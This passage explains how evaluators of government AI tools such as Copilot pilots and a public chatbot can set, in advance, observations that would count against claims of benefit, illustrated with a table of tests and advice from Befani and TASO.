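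Still, the department did report an unwelcome result, that it had found no evidence that time savings improved productivity. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) put "no productivity improvement" in its headline, which goes further than the evidence because the department had collected little data on productivity. It seems more likely that nobody looked for the effects missing from the report than that somebody hid them, and the pilot's three-month length may be enough to explain the gaps. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) focused its own Copilot trial just as narrowly, on time saved, job satisfaction and quality of work.

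### Deciding in advance what would count against the claim

Critics can object that contribution analysis will justify any story, and the evaluation of the government chatbot shows why. The evaluators treat more messages per conversation as a sign that users find the answers useful, but add that too many would suggest users are struggling. Because they set no limit in advance, they could read almost any number as a success. They also take more frequent use as a sign of engagement, but if use had fallen, they could have said that people were getting what they needed the first time.

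The best reply is to write down, before seeing the data, which results would count against the claim. The claim has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be false. Befani gives "the programme had benefits" as an example of a claim that is too vague, because even a disastrous programme probably helped somebody. For the chatbot, the evaluators could commit to the following tests.

| Observation | Supports the claim that the chatbot helped | Counts against it |
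|---|---|---|
| Calls, by subject | Calls fall mainly on subjects the chatbot can answer | Calls fall just as much on other subjects |
| Days when only the chatbot fails | Calls rise towards their old level | Calls do not change |
| A random half of visitors get the old chatbot with updated information | The new chatbot leads to fewer calls | Both lead to the same number of calls |
| Mistakes on forms by chatbot users | Mistakes stay level or fall | Mistakes rise, so some users may have acted on wrong answers instead of calling |

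Evaluators may still revise the theory when a test contradicts it. TASO advises that the bigger the revision, the more important it is to derive and test new predictions. For example, if calls about all subjects fell equally, the evaluators might suggest that the chatbot had improved people's trust in the whole website. They would then have to find a group that never saw the chatbot and check that its trust had not also risen.

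Writing tests in advance does not prevent evaluators from choosing easy ones. Befani recommends searching as hard for evidence that could refute a theory as for evidence that could confirm it, and testing at least a handful of competing theories. The department could ask for some of the tests from people who doubt the claim, such as a call-centre manager who believes that the website overhaul caused most of the change.
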